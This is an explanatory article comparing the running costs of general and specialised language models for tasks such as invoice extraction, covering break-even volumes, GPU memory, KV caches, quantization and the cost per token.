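# General versus specialised AI models: what each costs to run at scale, and when to distil one into the other

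## General models, specialised models and what it costs to run them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then read, write, translate, summarise and answer questions. The best known power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies also use them for narrow, repetitive work, such as sorting customer emails or copying figures from documents into a database. For that work, a company can pay for a large model that can do many kinds of work, or find something cheaper that does only the one job.

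Suppose a company receives a million invoices a month and needs the supplier, invoice number, date and total from each. It has roughly three ways to get them.

A company can send every invoice to a general model (a large language model built to handle almost any task) with a written instruction naming the fields to extract. This takes very little preparation. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez (2026) tested two general models on Spanish electricity invoices without extra training for the job, and the better one reached an F1 score of 97.61%. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of the values on the page that the system found, and a perfect score is 100%.

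The company can instead train a specialised model, usually a small one, for this task. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did so for bank cheques, which, like invoices, all carry the same fields. They generated 3,748 artificial cheque images, trained several small models on 2,998 of them and tested the models on the other 750. One small model reached an F1 of 0.983, against 0.928 for GPT-5, the best of the general models, which had no training on cheques. Most of the gap came from dates. The general models tended to return every date-like string on the cheque, whereas the trained models had learned to copy only the relevant one. The general models are from 2025 and the cheques all came from templates, so newer models and messier documents might well narrow the gap.

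Finally, the company can have a general model write an ordinary program once, then run that program on each invoice. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 5,680 invoices. A program made only of fixed text-matching rules got 20.3% of the key fields right, because invoices from hundreds of suppliers differ too much in layout and wording. A program that handled the routine steps and called the general model only to read the fields got 80.0%, the same as the general model doing the whole job every time. It also roughly halved the typical waiting time.

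### Terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and providers usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a large general model, is listed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Patel and colleagues count about 1,500 tokens for a cheque image and 80 for the answer. At Astra's price, that comes to 1.9 cents a document, or $19,000 for a million documents, excluding any tokens the model uses to work out the answer.

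A model's size is the number of parameters, or learned numbers, that it contains. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that more parameters generally go with better output and directly increase the computing resources a model needs. While the model runs, a graphics processor (GPU) has to hold the parameters in its fast memory (VRAM), along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for each conversation. Running a finished model is called inference, and it happens at every use, whereas training happens once or occasionally.

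Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's machines.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a chosen task. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher", usually a larger model. The two overlap in practice. If the invoice company has a general model label 3,000 invoices and then fine-tunes a small model on those labels, it has done both. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) states that fine-tuning does not change a model's running cost, while distillation into a smaller student cuts that cost roughly in proportion to the reduction in size.

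A router chooses which model answers each request. *Pre-Inference Routing for Cost-Efficient Document Field Extraction* (Rajendran, 2026) describes one that checks a document for visible signs of difficulty, such as blur or crowded lines. It then chooses between Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8, at five times those prices. Compared with sending everything to Opus, the router cut costs by about a third on receipts and 77% on faxed advertising forms, while F1 stayed within 0.02. It did not work on invoices. Haiku did worse than Opus on 67% of them, but nothing the router could measure beforehand showed which ones.

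### Size and breadth

Small and specialised are different properties. A small model has few parameters, and a specialised model can do only a narrow range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI by the range of tasks alone.

A large model can therefore be a specialist. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a software engineering model that the company, which makes a code editor, built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters, here 32 billion, so it costs less to run than its full size suggests. Cursor continued the model's training on data that was mostly code, then trained it on coding tasks. Cursor reports that its cost to serve Composer 2 is lower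 than the prices of the leading models, but those prices include whatever margin the other companies take.

Small models can also be general. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the examples of Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, which each have under 30 billion parameters and fit on a single consumer GPU once compressed. Docling, a family of models that turn PDF files into text, is both small and specialised, and its smallest model has 258 million parameters.

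The cutoff for a "small" model is a matter of convention. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), NVIDIA researchers call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025, that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The O'Reilly article suggests that developers care more about whether they can run the model themselves.

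The cost of running a model depends much more on its size than on the range of tasks it can do, so a company that fine-tunes a large model to read invoices gets a better invoice reader at about the same price per token. It saves money only if the job is narrow enough to be done with a smaller model, or with no model at all. Chess is an extreme case. Stockfish, a program that searches through possible moves, has run on home computers since 2008 and plays far better than any human, while early versions of ChatGPT often made illegal moves.

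### The break-even volume

Suppose the general model costs c_G per task and needs no set-up. The specialised option costs F once, for data, training and engineering, and then c_S per task. After Q tasks the company has spent c_G × Q on the general model, or F + c_S × Q on the specialised one. The two totals are equal when

Q = F / (c_G − c_S)

and above that number of tasks, the break-even volume, the specialised option is cheaper. This assumes that c_S is lower than c_G. If it is not, the set-up cost never comes back.

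In a hypothetical example, setting up the specialised model costs $5,000, and each task costs $0.001 on that model and $0.01 on the general one. Each task then saves $0.009, so the set-up cost is recovered after about 556,000 tasks ($5,000 / $0.009). A company that processes a million invoices a month breaks even in 17 days, while one that processes 10,000 a month needs more than four and a half years. If the general model's price halves to $0.005, the saving per task falls to $0.004 and the break-even volume more than doubles, to 1.25 million tasks.

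The same formula applies to a program that a general model writes once. F is then the cost of writing and testing the program, and c_S is close to zero if the program never calls a model. This is how Trooskens and colleagues get a break-even of about 17 uses on a cleanly structured task, counting only tokens.

*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tested models on contract extraction and found that a small trained model cost $0.018 per contract, while large commercial models cost between $0.149 and $0.456. Compared with the cheapest large model, the small one would recover a $5,000 set-up cost after about 38,000 contracts. But the $0.018 figure depends on processing contracts in batches. When contracts were processed one at a time, the small model was only competitive on cost with the cheapest large one.

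Patel and colleagues add GPU rent, which matters to anyone who runs their own model. Their hypothetical company leases one GPU for $734 a month whether or not documents arrive, and each extra document then costs almost nothing until the GPU reaches capacity. Set-up costs $15,000, including $6,000 to label the training cheques at $2 each and $7,500 for 50 hours of engineering. They compare this with a service that turns the image into text and passes it to GPT-4.1, at $0.003 a document and $8,000 for set-up. Over a year, the self-run model costs $7,000 more to set up and $8,808 in rent. Dividing the total by twelve months and by $0.003 gives a break-even of about 439,000 documents a month. With GPT-5, which they estimate at $0.025 a document and $5,000 for set-up, the same formula gives about 63,000 a month.

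A more general version starts from computing work instead of dollars. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the lifetime computation of a model as

C = κND + ρNQ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in training, and Q here the number of tokens that the model will ever produce. The constants κ and ρ convert these into arithmetic operations for training and for inference. The first term falls due once and the second grows with use. Since N appears in both, a smaller model is cheaper throughout, but it needs more training data to match a larger one, and a developer may accept a bigger training bill to get a smaller model to run. Zhao and Ren point to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter, where a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget gives about 20.

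Comparing a small model S with a large model L of equal quality, the lifetime costs meet at

Q = (κ/ρ) × (N_S × D_S − N_L × D_L) / (N_L − N_S)

If a 20-billion-parameter model trained on only 2 trillion tokens did as well as that small Llama, and a token took three times as much compute in training as in inference, the small Llama's savings in inference would offset its extra training after about 20 trillion output tokens. At 80 tokens an invoice, that is 250 billion invoices. No single company processes that many, so training a model from scratch makes sense for a developer who can spread the cost over a great many users. The invoice company starts from someone else's open-weight model, and its F covers only the last step.

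*Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) arrives at a similar scale by a different method. It spreads the cost of experiments, training and hardware manufacturing over every use of a model. In its worked example, the cost per use stays extremely sensitive to the model's lifespan until the model has been used at least tens of billions of times.

Zhao and Ren also consider a company that does not know how many tasks it will have. With fixed unit costs, the expected saving depends only on average demand, but the chance of saving anything also depends on how demand is spread around that average. In the $5,000 example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance of 5 million tasks and a four-in-five chance of 100,000. Average demand is 1.08 million tasks, well above break-even, and the expected saving is $4,720, but the company has a four-in-five chance of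 losing $4,100.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation holds only if both models do the job equally well. Otherwise, it must include the cost of correcting mistakes. Suppose the specialised model makes one more mistake per hundred invoices than the general one, and each mistake takes $0.50 of somebody's time to correct. That cuts the saving per task by half a cent and raises the break-even volume from 556,000 to 1.25 million. At $0.90 a mistake, there is no saving. Including this cost can also favour the specialised model, as it would have on the cheques.

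Staff time is harder to estimate than computing. Patel and colleagues calculate that spending $1,000 a month on maintaining their self-run model would raise the break-even from 439,000 documents a month to about 770,000, and they note that production systems under heavy review typically need three to ten times as much engineering as they assumed. The amount of labelling needed is also uncertain. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a small open-weight model that picks among written options, until it roughly matched Jev, a commercial rival. This took between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples, depending on the domain, and on one dataset, LIAR2, no number they tried was enough. At $2 a label, labelling alone would add $500 to $16,000 to F.

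The work also changes. When Patel and colleagues tested their models on a public set of 400 Indian-style cheques, one model's score fell from 0.983 to 0.593. Every cheque in its training data was dated 2024, and it returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400. The prices of general models change too, which shifts c_G after the company has paid F.

Published break-even figures often omit items such as retries and maintenance, and careful ones list what they omit. *TRACER* (2026) trains an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) to carry less old material from one step to the next. It reports that the $2,800 training cost is recovered in 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day. That figure excludes retries, maintenance, changes in the incoming work and the value of any change in how often the agent succeeds.

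People agree on the algebra but disagree about these missing terms and the values of F, c_S and c_G. The NVIDIA researchers hold that most calls AI agents make are narrow and repetitive enough for small specialised models to handle adequately and more cheaply. Supporters of one large shared model reply that a larger model understands language better than a smaller one of the same generation, and that adding a new task to it needs almost no set-up. Trooskens and colleagues argue that many business processes need intelligence to design but not to repeat, so the general model should write a program to run the process and then answer only the questions that rules cannot settle.

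## How much memory a model needs

The running costs in the break-even formula, c_S and c_G, depend on how much hardware each model needs, and memory usually determines that. To produce a token, a GPU reads the model's parameters and multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far. It can do this quickly only when the parameters are in VRAM, because its links to all other memory are much slower. A company that runs its own model therefore needs enough VRAM to hold the whole model, even to process one invoice.

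The weights, or parameters, take up the same amount of memory however many people use the model, but the KV cache grows with the number and length of active conversations.

### Weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB (a gigabyte is a billion bytes). Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, a common choice, the same weights take up 4 GB.

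NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, and AMD's MI455X has 432 GB. The eight GPUs in NVIDIA's *DGX B300* server have 2.1 TB in total. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB, and AMD's Helios rack has 31 TB.

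The table shows the memory calculation for four open-weight models. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is included only because its design makes the arithmetic easy. The largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | Fits on | At 4 bits | Fits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | consumer card | 4 GB | consumer card |
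| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | one data-centre GPU | 13.5 GB | consumer card |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | server | 142 GB | one data-centre GPU |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | rack | 1,400 GB | server |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat bigger, because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters. *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a personal computer that can run very large models, puts the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 900 GB, or 4.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes about 160 GB.

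Nor can a model use every byte on a GPU. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, give the smallest number of GPUs that a model needs as

N = (P × b + M) / (η × V), rounded up

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, M the memory for the KV cache and other working data, V the memory of one GPU, and η the share of it that the software can use, typically 0.8 to 0.9. Taking η as 0.9 and leaving out M, Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs six Rubin GPUs, or 20 of the older H100, which has 80 GB.

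Outsiders cannot calculate how much memory the general models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google need, because those companies do not usually publish parameter counts. Xu and colleagues cite outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, ranging from 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are mixtures of experts, and the table counts all their parameters. Each of Kimi K3's 93 layers except one has 896 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and each token passes through 16 of them. Only 104 billion of Kimi K3's parameters, or 3.7% of the total, are active for any one token.

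The experts a token doesn't use still have to be in VRAM. The model chooses experts layer by layer for each token, so the software cannot load the right ones far in advance, and the next token may need different ones. With many users at once, almost every expert is in use. If the choices were spread evenly, 256 tokens from different conversations would together use 99% of the experts in a layer.

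Xu and colleagues separate total parameters, which largely determine memory, from active parameters, which determine the computation per token. In a dense model such as Qwen 3.8 27B, every token uses every parameter. Kimi K3 has about four times as many active parameters as Qwen but needs about a hundred times as much memory for its weights.

### The KV cache

To produce the next token, a language model refers back to the earlier ones. In each layer it compares the new token with a "key" for every earlier token, to work out which ones matter, and then combines their "values", which hold the information to pass on. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the GPU keeps them in VRAM. In a standard design, each token adds

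2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

to the cache. The 2 covers the key and the value, the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the whole cache, which is the form that *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) uses.

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and its KV cache normally stores each number in two bytes. Counting both keys and values, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. One conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 13.1 GB of cache, nearly as much as the model's weights at 16 bits. If the weights are stored at 4 bits, the cache is larger than the weights after about 30,000 tokens.

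How many requests a card can handle at once depends on their length. A document of 1,580 tokens including the answer, the size of the cheques that Patel and colleagues counted, needs 0.2 GB of cache. On a 32 GB card with 90% of the memory usable, Llama's 16-bit weights leave 12.8 GB, which is enough for about 60 such documents at once but not quite enough for one 100,000-token conversation. With 4-bit weights, the card has room for about 120 documents or one long conversation.

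The number of requests that fit in memory limits the batch size, and each token costs more in a small batch because fewer requests share the time spent reading the weights. AI agents reach this limit soonest because they add the result of every search, command or opened file to their context, which can grow very long over a few hundred steps. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists a KV cache that fills the GPU as one of the predictable ways large open-weight models fail as agents.

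A smaller model can have a larger cache. Qwen 3.8 27B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. The other 48 layers keep a running summary whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Qwen's cache therefore grows by 65,536 bytes per token, half as fast as Llama's. With Qwen's weights at 4 bits, a 32 GB card can hold two 100,000-token sessions, but not one at the model's full length of 262,144 tokens.

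### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so quantization rounds every parameter. This can make the model less accurate.

NVIDIA (2026) converted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its own 4-bit format and ran the model on four benchmarks before and after. The score for recalling facts from long documents went from 0.658 to 0.655, customer service with tools from 0.943 to 0.942, and instruction following from 0.788 to 0.795, while scientific coding stayed at 0.481. Differences this small, in both directions, look like noise. But according to Hugging Face, DeepSeek released the model with its expert weights already at 4 bits and the rest at 8, so NVIDIA probably measured a move from one 4-bit format to another. The result doesn't show how much accuracy a 16-bit model would lose if converted to 4 bits.

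Developers can also round parameters during training, so that the model learns ones that still work when rounded. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onwards. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Kimi K3 scores 93.5, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no 16-bit score for Kimi K3 to compare this with, but a model trained for 4-bit weights can evidently come close to the strongest general models of mid-2026.

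A company that downloads a 16-bit model and compresses it afterwards can be less sure how well the result will perform. FriendliAI, which distributes a compressed Qwen 3.8 27B, warns that the scores on Qwen's model card come from the 16-bit weights. Average benchmark scores could also hide a loss on one kind of input, such as dates on faded invoices. The company would have to test the compressed model on its own documents, which adds a little to the set-up cost F.

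### Splitting a model over several GPUs

When a model does not fit on one GPU, the operator can split it across several. Each GPU can hold some of the layers, part of every layer, or some of the experts. The GPUs then have to exchange partial results, often many times for each token, and they do no useful work while they wait.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, estimates the delay for a dense model whose layers are each divided over N GPUs. With short texts and a suitable batch, the time per token is roughly

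layers × 4 × 2 μs × (√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

where W is the size of the weights and B the speed at which one GPU reads its memory. The first term is time spent waiting for other GPUs, at four exchanges per layer, and the second is time spent reading weights.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 reads 3.35 TB per second. Four H100s would need about 11.1 milliseconds per token, including 0.6 of waiting. Sixteen would need 4.5 milliseconds, including 1.9 of waiting. Sixty-four would be slower than sixteen, at 5.1 milliseconds, because they would spend 87% of that time waiting.

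Network layout also matters. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of hardware layout, network settings and ways to divide the model. Communication took 89% of the time on average, and 96% for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These averages include weak layouts, so a well-tuned system should do better. The fastest Kimi K3 combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55 seconds.

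Erdil argues that memory capacity rarely limits an otherwise efficient set-up on NVIDIA hardware. Providers with heavy traffic already spread each model over many GPUs for speed, so they have memory to spare. NVIDIA's instructions for the 4-bit DeepSeek-V4-Flash are consistent with this. They specify eight B200 GPUs, which together have about nine times the memory that the weights need. But Erdil's claim concerns short texts, where the KV cache hardly matters. It is also of little use to a company that has one GPU or whose agents run for hours.

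### Moving data to ordinary memory

Servers also have ordinary memory attached to the central processor (CPU), usually more than the GPUs have. NVIDIA pairs two Rubin GPUs, which have 576 GB of HBM between them, with a CPU that has up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would fit in the combined memory. But the GPUs read their own memory at 38.5 TB per second, while the link to the CPU carries 1.8 TB per second.

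That might be tolerable for one user. Kimi K3's active parameters take 52 GB at 4 bits, so even if all of them had to cross the link, the model would generate roughly 35 tokens a second, at about 29 milliseconds each. In a large batch, the tokens together need nearly all the experts, including the roughly 0.9 TB that do not fit in the HBM. Moving those takes about half a second per step, and each user gets only one token per step. So this arrangement suits a single researcher much better than a service with hundreds of users.

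*HyPAIC* and *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (2026) propose using high-bandwidth flash, a new type of memory, for models of this size. *HyPAIC* reports that its design could run up to four times as many tasks at once on a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, with each generating 50 tokens per second.

The KV cache is easier to move than the weights, because the GPU does not need it while an agent waits for a web page or a person's reply. Reloading the 13.1 GB cache from the Llama example would take 7 milliseconds over NVIDIA's link, or 1.3 seconds from a solid-state drive (SSD) that reads 10 GB per second. Instead of storing the cache, the operator can discard it and recompute it when needed.

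### Compressing the cache

Developers can also design models that store less per token. DeepSeek's V4 models merge the keys and values of 4 neighbouring tokens into one entry in some layers and 128 in others, and store most of the numbers in 8 bits. Hugging Face estimates that their cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common earlier design with 8 KV heads.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that reduces cache memory further by sharing one set of keys and values across several layers and storing them in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the conversation takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. A 100,000-token session therefore takes 89 MB, plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens. The same session on Llama 3 8B takes about 147 times as much, although that model has only 8 billion parameters and V4.1-Flash has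 552 billion.

V4.1-Flash is also much larger than V4-Flash, and its weights take 134 GB more at 4 bits. But it uses about 2,700 fewer bytes of cache per token, so it needs less memory in total once a server holds more than about 50 million tokens in cache, or 500 sessions of 100,000 tokens each. V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, and if those are in VRAM too, the threshold is nearer 90 million tokens. DeepSeek (2026) has since retired V4-Flash from its API and sends requests for it to V4.1-Flash.

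A model has to be trained with this kind of compression, so a company cannot simply apply it to a model it already uses. It may also reduce accuracy. On a test that asks for one of eight similar items hidden in a long text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores above 0.82 on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. Without an uncompressed version of the same model to compare, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from compression. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from storing the cache in 4 bits.

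### The supply of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in late 2026. SK Hynix, one of its three main makers, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, Fortune). By August, manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 output, according to industry sources cited in Han (2026), *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*.

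Prices are likely to rise further. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July that HBM could more than double in price in 2027, according to memory industry sources who spoke to the trade paper DigiTimes. The sources attributed this to demand for Rubin GPUs, the higher cost of making the newest generation of HBM, and long-term contracts that tie up supply. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) relays a more specific forecast from the Korea Economic Daily that a 36 GB stack might go from $600 to $1,300. This forecast is second-hand, but it agrees with the DigiTimes report.

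At those prices, the memory in one Rubin GPU would rise from $4,800 to $10,400. Enough HBM for Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would rise from about $23,000 to $51,000, and enough for Qwen 3.8 27B's from $225 to $490. GPU buyers pay more than this because the price also covers the processor and the maker's margin. The dollar gap between a large and a small model would more than double, although a provider with many customers can divide the cost of one copy of the weights among them. A company with several narrow tasks can also spread the cost of one base model across them, on a smaller scale, because many LoRA adapters can share it in VRAM.

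Consumer cards don't use HBM, but they still use DRAM, the type of memory chip that HBM is made from. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix has sold out of both through 2029. An operator who moves weights or caches into ordinary memory to save on HBM is therefore buying from the same sold-out factories.

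## What it costs to produce a token

Operators pay for a GPU by the hour, either as rent or by spreading the purchase price over the years they use it. A token therefore costs the GPU's hourly price multiplied by the GPU time it takes up. Erdil calculates that time from the model's size and the GPU's data-sheet speeds for arithmetic and reading memory.

### One GPU and short texts

For each new token, the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch but does separate arithmetic for each request, at about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The GPU can read and calculate at the same time, so if the texts are short enough to ignore the KV cache,

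time per token = the larger of p × N / B and 2 × N × b / C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C the operations per second and b the batch size. Each step gives all b requests one token, so dividing by b gives the GPU time per token:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of p × N / (b × B) and 2 × N / C

The reading time per token shrinks as the batch grows, because more requests share it. The arithmetic per token stays the same. The two are equal at the best batch size, b*. Setting p × N / (b × B) equal to 2 × N / C and solving for b gives

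b* = p × C / (2 × B)

N cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the GPU and the number format but not on the model's size. In a smaller batch, the GPU's arithmetic units are idle part of the time while they wait for memory, so each token costs more. A larger batch slows token generation for every user without lowering the cost per token, so the operator should send the extra requests to another GPU.

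NVIDIA's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 TB per second from memory. Its best batch size is therefore 2 × 989 trillion / (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295 requests. Reading the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B takes 4.8 milliseconds, so each of the 295 users gets 209 tokens a second and the GPU produces about 62,000. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, the minimum cost is $0.009 per million tokens. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the minimum is $0.079. That model needs more than one H100, but the minimum is the same if the GPUs lose no time communicating. A single request running alone would get its tokens no faster and would cost 295 times as much per token.

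### A newer GPU

NVIDIA's GB300 racks each hold 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rack at 1,080 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 576 TB per second of memory bandwidth. That is 15 quadrillion operations and 8 TB per second for each GPU, which gives a best batch size of about 469.

At that batch size, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.07 GPU-seconds per million tokens on the newer GPU, compared with 16.2 on the H100. Even if the newer GPU rented for $6 an hour, the cost floor would be about $0.002 per million tokens, roughly a fifth of the H100's. Part of this gain comes from using fewer bits, since the H100 itself does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

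In this comparison, the newer GPU does arithmetic 15 times faster, but its memory is only 2.4 times faster. An operator who serves one request at a time gets only the 2.4-fold speedup, because memory speed is the limit in small batches. The newer GPU therefore saves the most money for operators with enough requests to fill it.

### Why real tokens cost more

For every output token, the GPU has to read the conversation's entire KV cache, which is too large to ignore for all but the shortest texts. When Llama 3 8B serves 295 requests at once, the caches together are larger than the model once the texts pass about 410 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, each output token needs a 13.1 GB read, which takes an H100 3.9 milliseconds and costs $2.17 per million output tokens, about 240 times the floor. A bigger batch does not lower this cost, because each conversation has its own cache.

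Erdil does the same calculation for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 KB per token, and gets $6.06 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token and should be around six times cheaper when speed is not a priority. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token, and at that size the same cache reads would cost about 1.5 cents per million tokens. In long sessions, a small model with an older design can therefore cost more per output token than a model many times its size.

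GPUs also run slower than their data sheets list. Erdil assumes that they sustain 70% of the listed arithmetic speed and 75% of the listed memory speed. The first assumption alone raises the minimum cost for the 70-billion-parameter model from $0.079 to $0.11.

GPUs that share a model also have to wait for one another. In Erdil's full calculation, each exchange of results takes at least 10.8 microseconds before any data moves. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, so the delay is about 3.5 milliseconds per step. This limits the model to about 290 steps a second, however many GPUs the operator adds.

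The hourly price of a GPU varies as well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of owning an A800, an older NVIDIA GPU, at about $0.79 an hour. That covers depreciation, electricity and maintenance, but not the server around it, the network or the staff. It also assumes that the GPU is always in use. At 70% utilisation, the cost rises to $1.13 per useful hour. Cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for comparable hardware.

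### Speed for each user

An operator can give each user faster tokens by spreading the model over more GPUs or running smaller batches, but both raise the cost per token. According to Erdil's simpler calculation, if GPUs could exchange unlimited amounts of data, the fastest possible service would cost only about three times as much as the cheapest. Real networks are slower, so fast service can cost much more than that.

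For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, Erdil estimates that a sensible setup is eight H100s serving 127 requests at once. Each user gets 69 tokens a second at $0.52 per million tokens, 6.6 times the floor. Using 13 GPUs raises the speed by a fifth, to 83 tokens a second, and the cost by a third, to $0.70. Providers evidently think customers will pay for speed. The calculation best matched their choices in 2024 under the assumption that a token's value rises with the cube of its speed, so that a customer would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast.

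Zhuang and colleagues measured the trade-off between cost and speed by running 2,993 medical requests through WiNGPT-2.7, a model with 32 billion parameters, on two A800 GPUs. Going from 8 simultaneous requests to 128 cut the cost of the whole set from $0.61 to $0.17. Each request slowed from 31 tokens a second to 7, and the wait for the first token rose from 0.12 to 0.61 seconds. The last doubling, from 64 requests to 128, cut the cost by only a tenth. The team wanted at least 20 tokens a second for medical staff who read the answers as they appear, which limited them to 16 requests at once and a cost of $0.36 for the set.

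Overnight jobs such as reading invoices can run at the cheap end of the range, whichever model does them, because nobody is waiting for the answers.

A smaller model has less of an advantage in speed than in cost. Erdil finds that the top speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model with four times as many parameters is about half as fast. Google's fastest times per token for three of its PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had 67 times as many parameters as the smallest and took eight times as long.

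The choice of hardware depends on the same trade-off. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark built by researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London, runs agent tasks on GPUs and newer kinds of chip. It reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

### Reading input and writing output

The GPU has all the input tokens from the start, so it can process thousands of them each time it reads the model's weights. It has to generate output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast it can process input, while memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can generate output. Erdil estimates that a GPU uses at least half of its arithmetic capacity when processing input, but only about 17% when generating output with Llama 3 70B. On that basis, input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, which was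 roughly the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is a fifth.

Suppose a model the size of Llama 3 8B runs on an H100, reading documents of 1,500 tokens and writing 80 tokens about each. With a full batch, each document takes about 24 milliseconds of GPU time for the input and about 6 for the output, including the cache reads. A million documents need roughly 8.4 GPU-hours, which cost $17, compared with $19,000 at Astra's list price. But a company that rents the GPU all month pays for 720 hours, even if it uses only 8.4.

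Epoch AI explains that a rack can use its arithmetic units while memory is busy if it starts on the input of new requests while writing output for earlier ones. The arithmetic and the memory reads then overlap, and a batch takes only as long as the slower of the two. Epoch's example is Kimi K2.6, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, an earlier version of Blackwell. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For a batch of B requests, the arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds in total and the memory reads take 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The fixed 869 milliseconds is the time it takes to read the weights a thousand times, once for each output token.

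In batches of up to about 870 requests, memory access takes longer than arithmetic. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and a larger batch only makes users wait. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the limit falls to about 130 requests.

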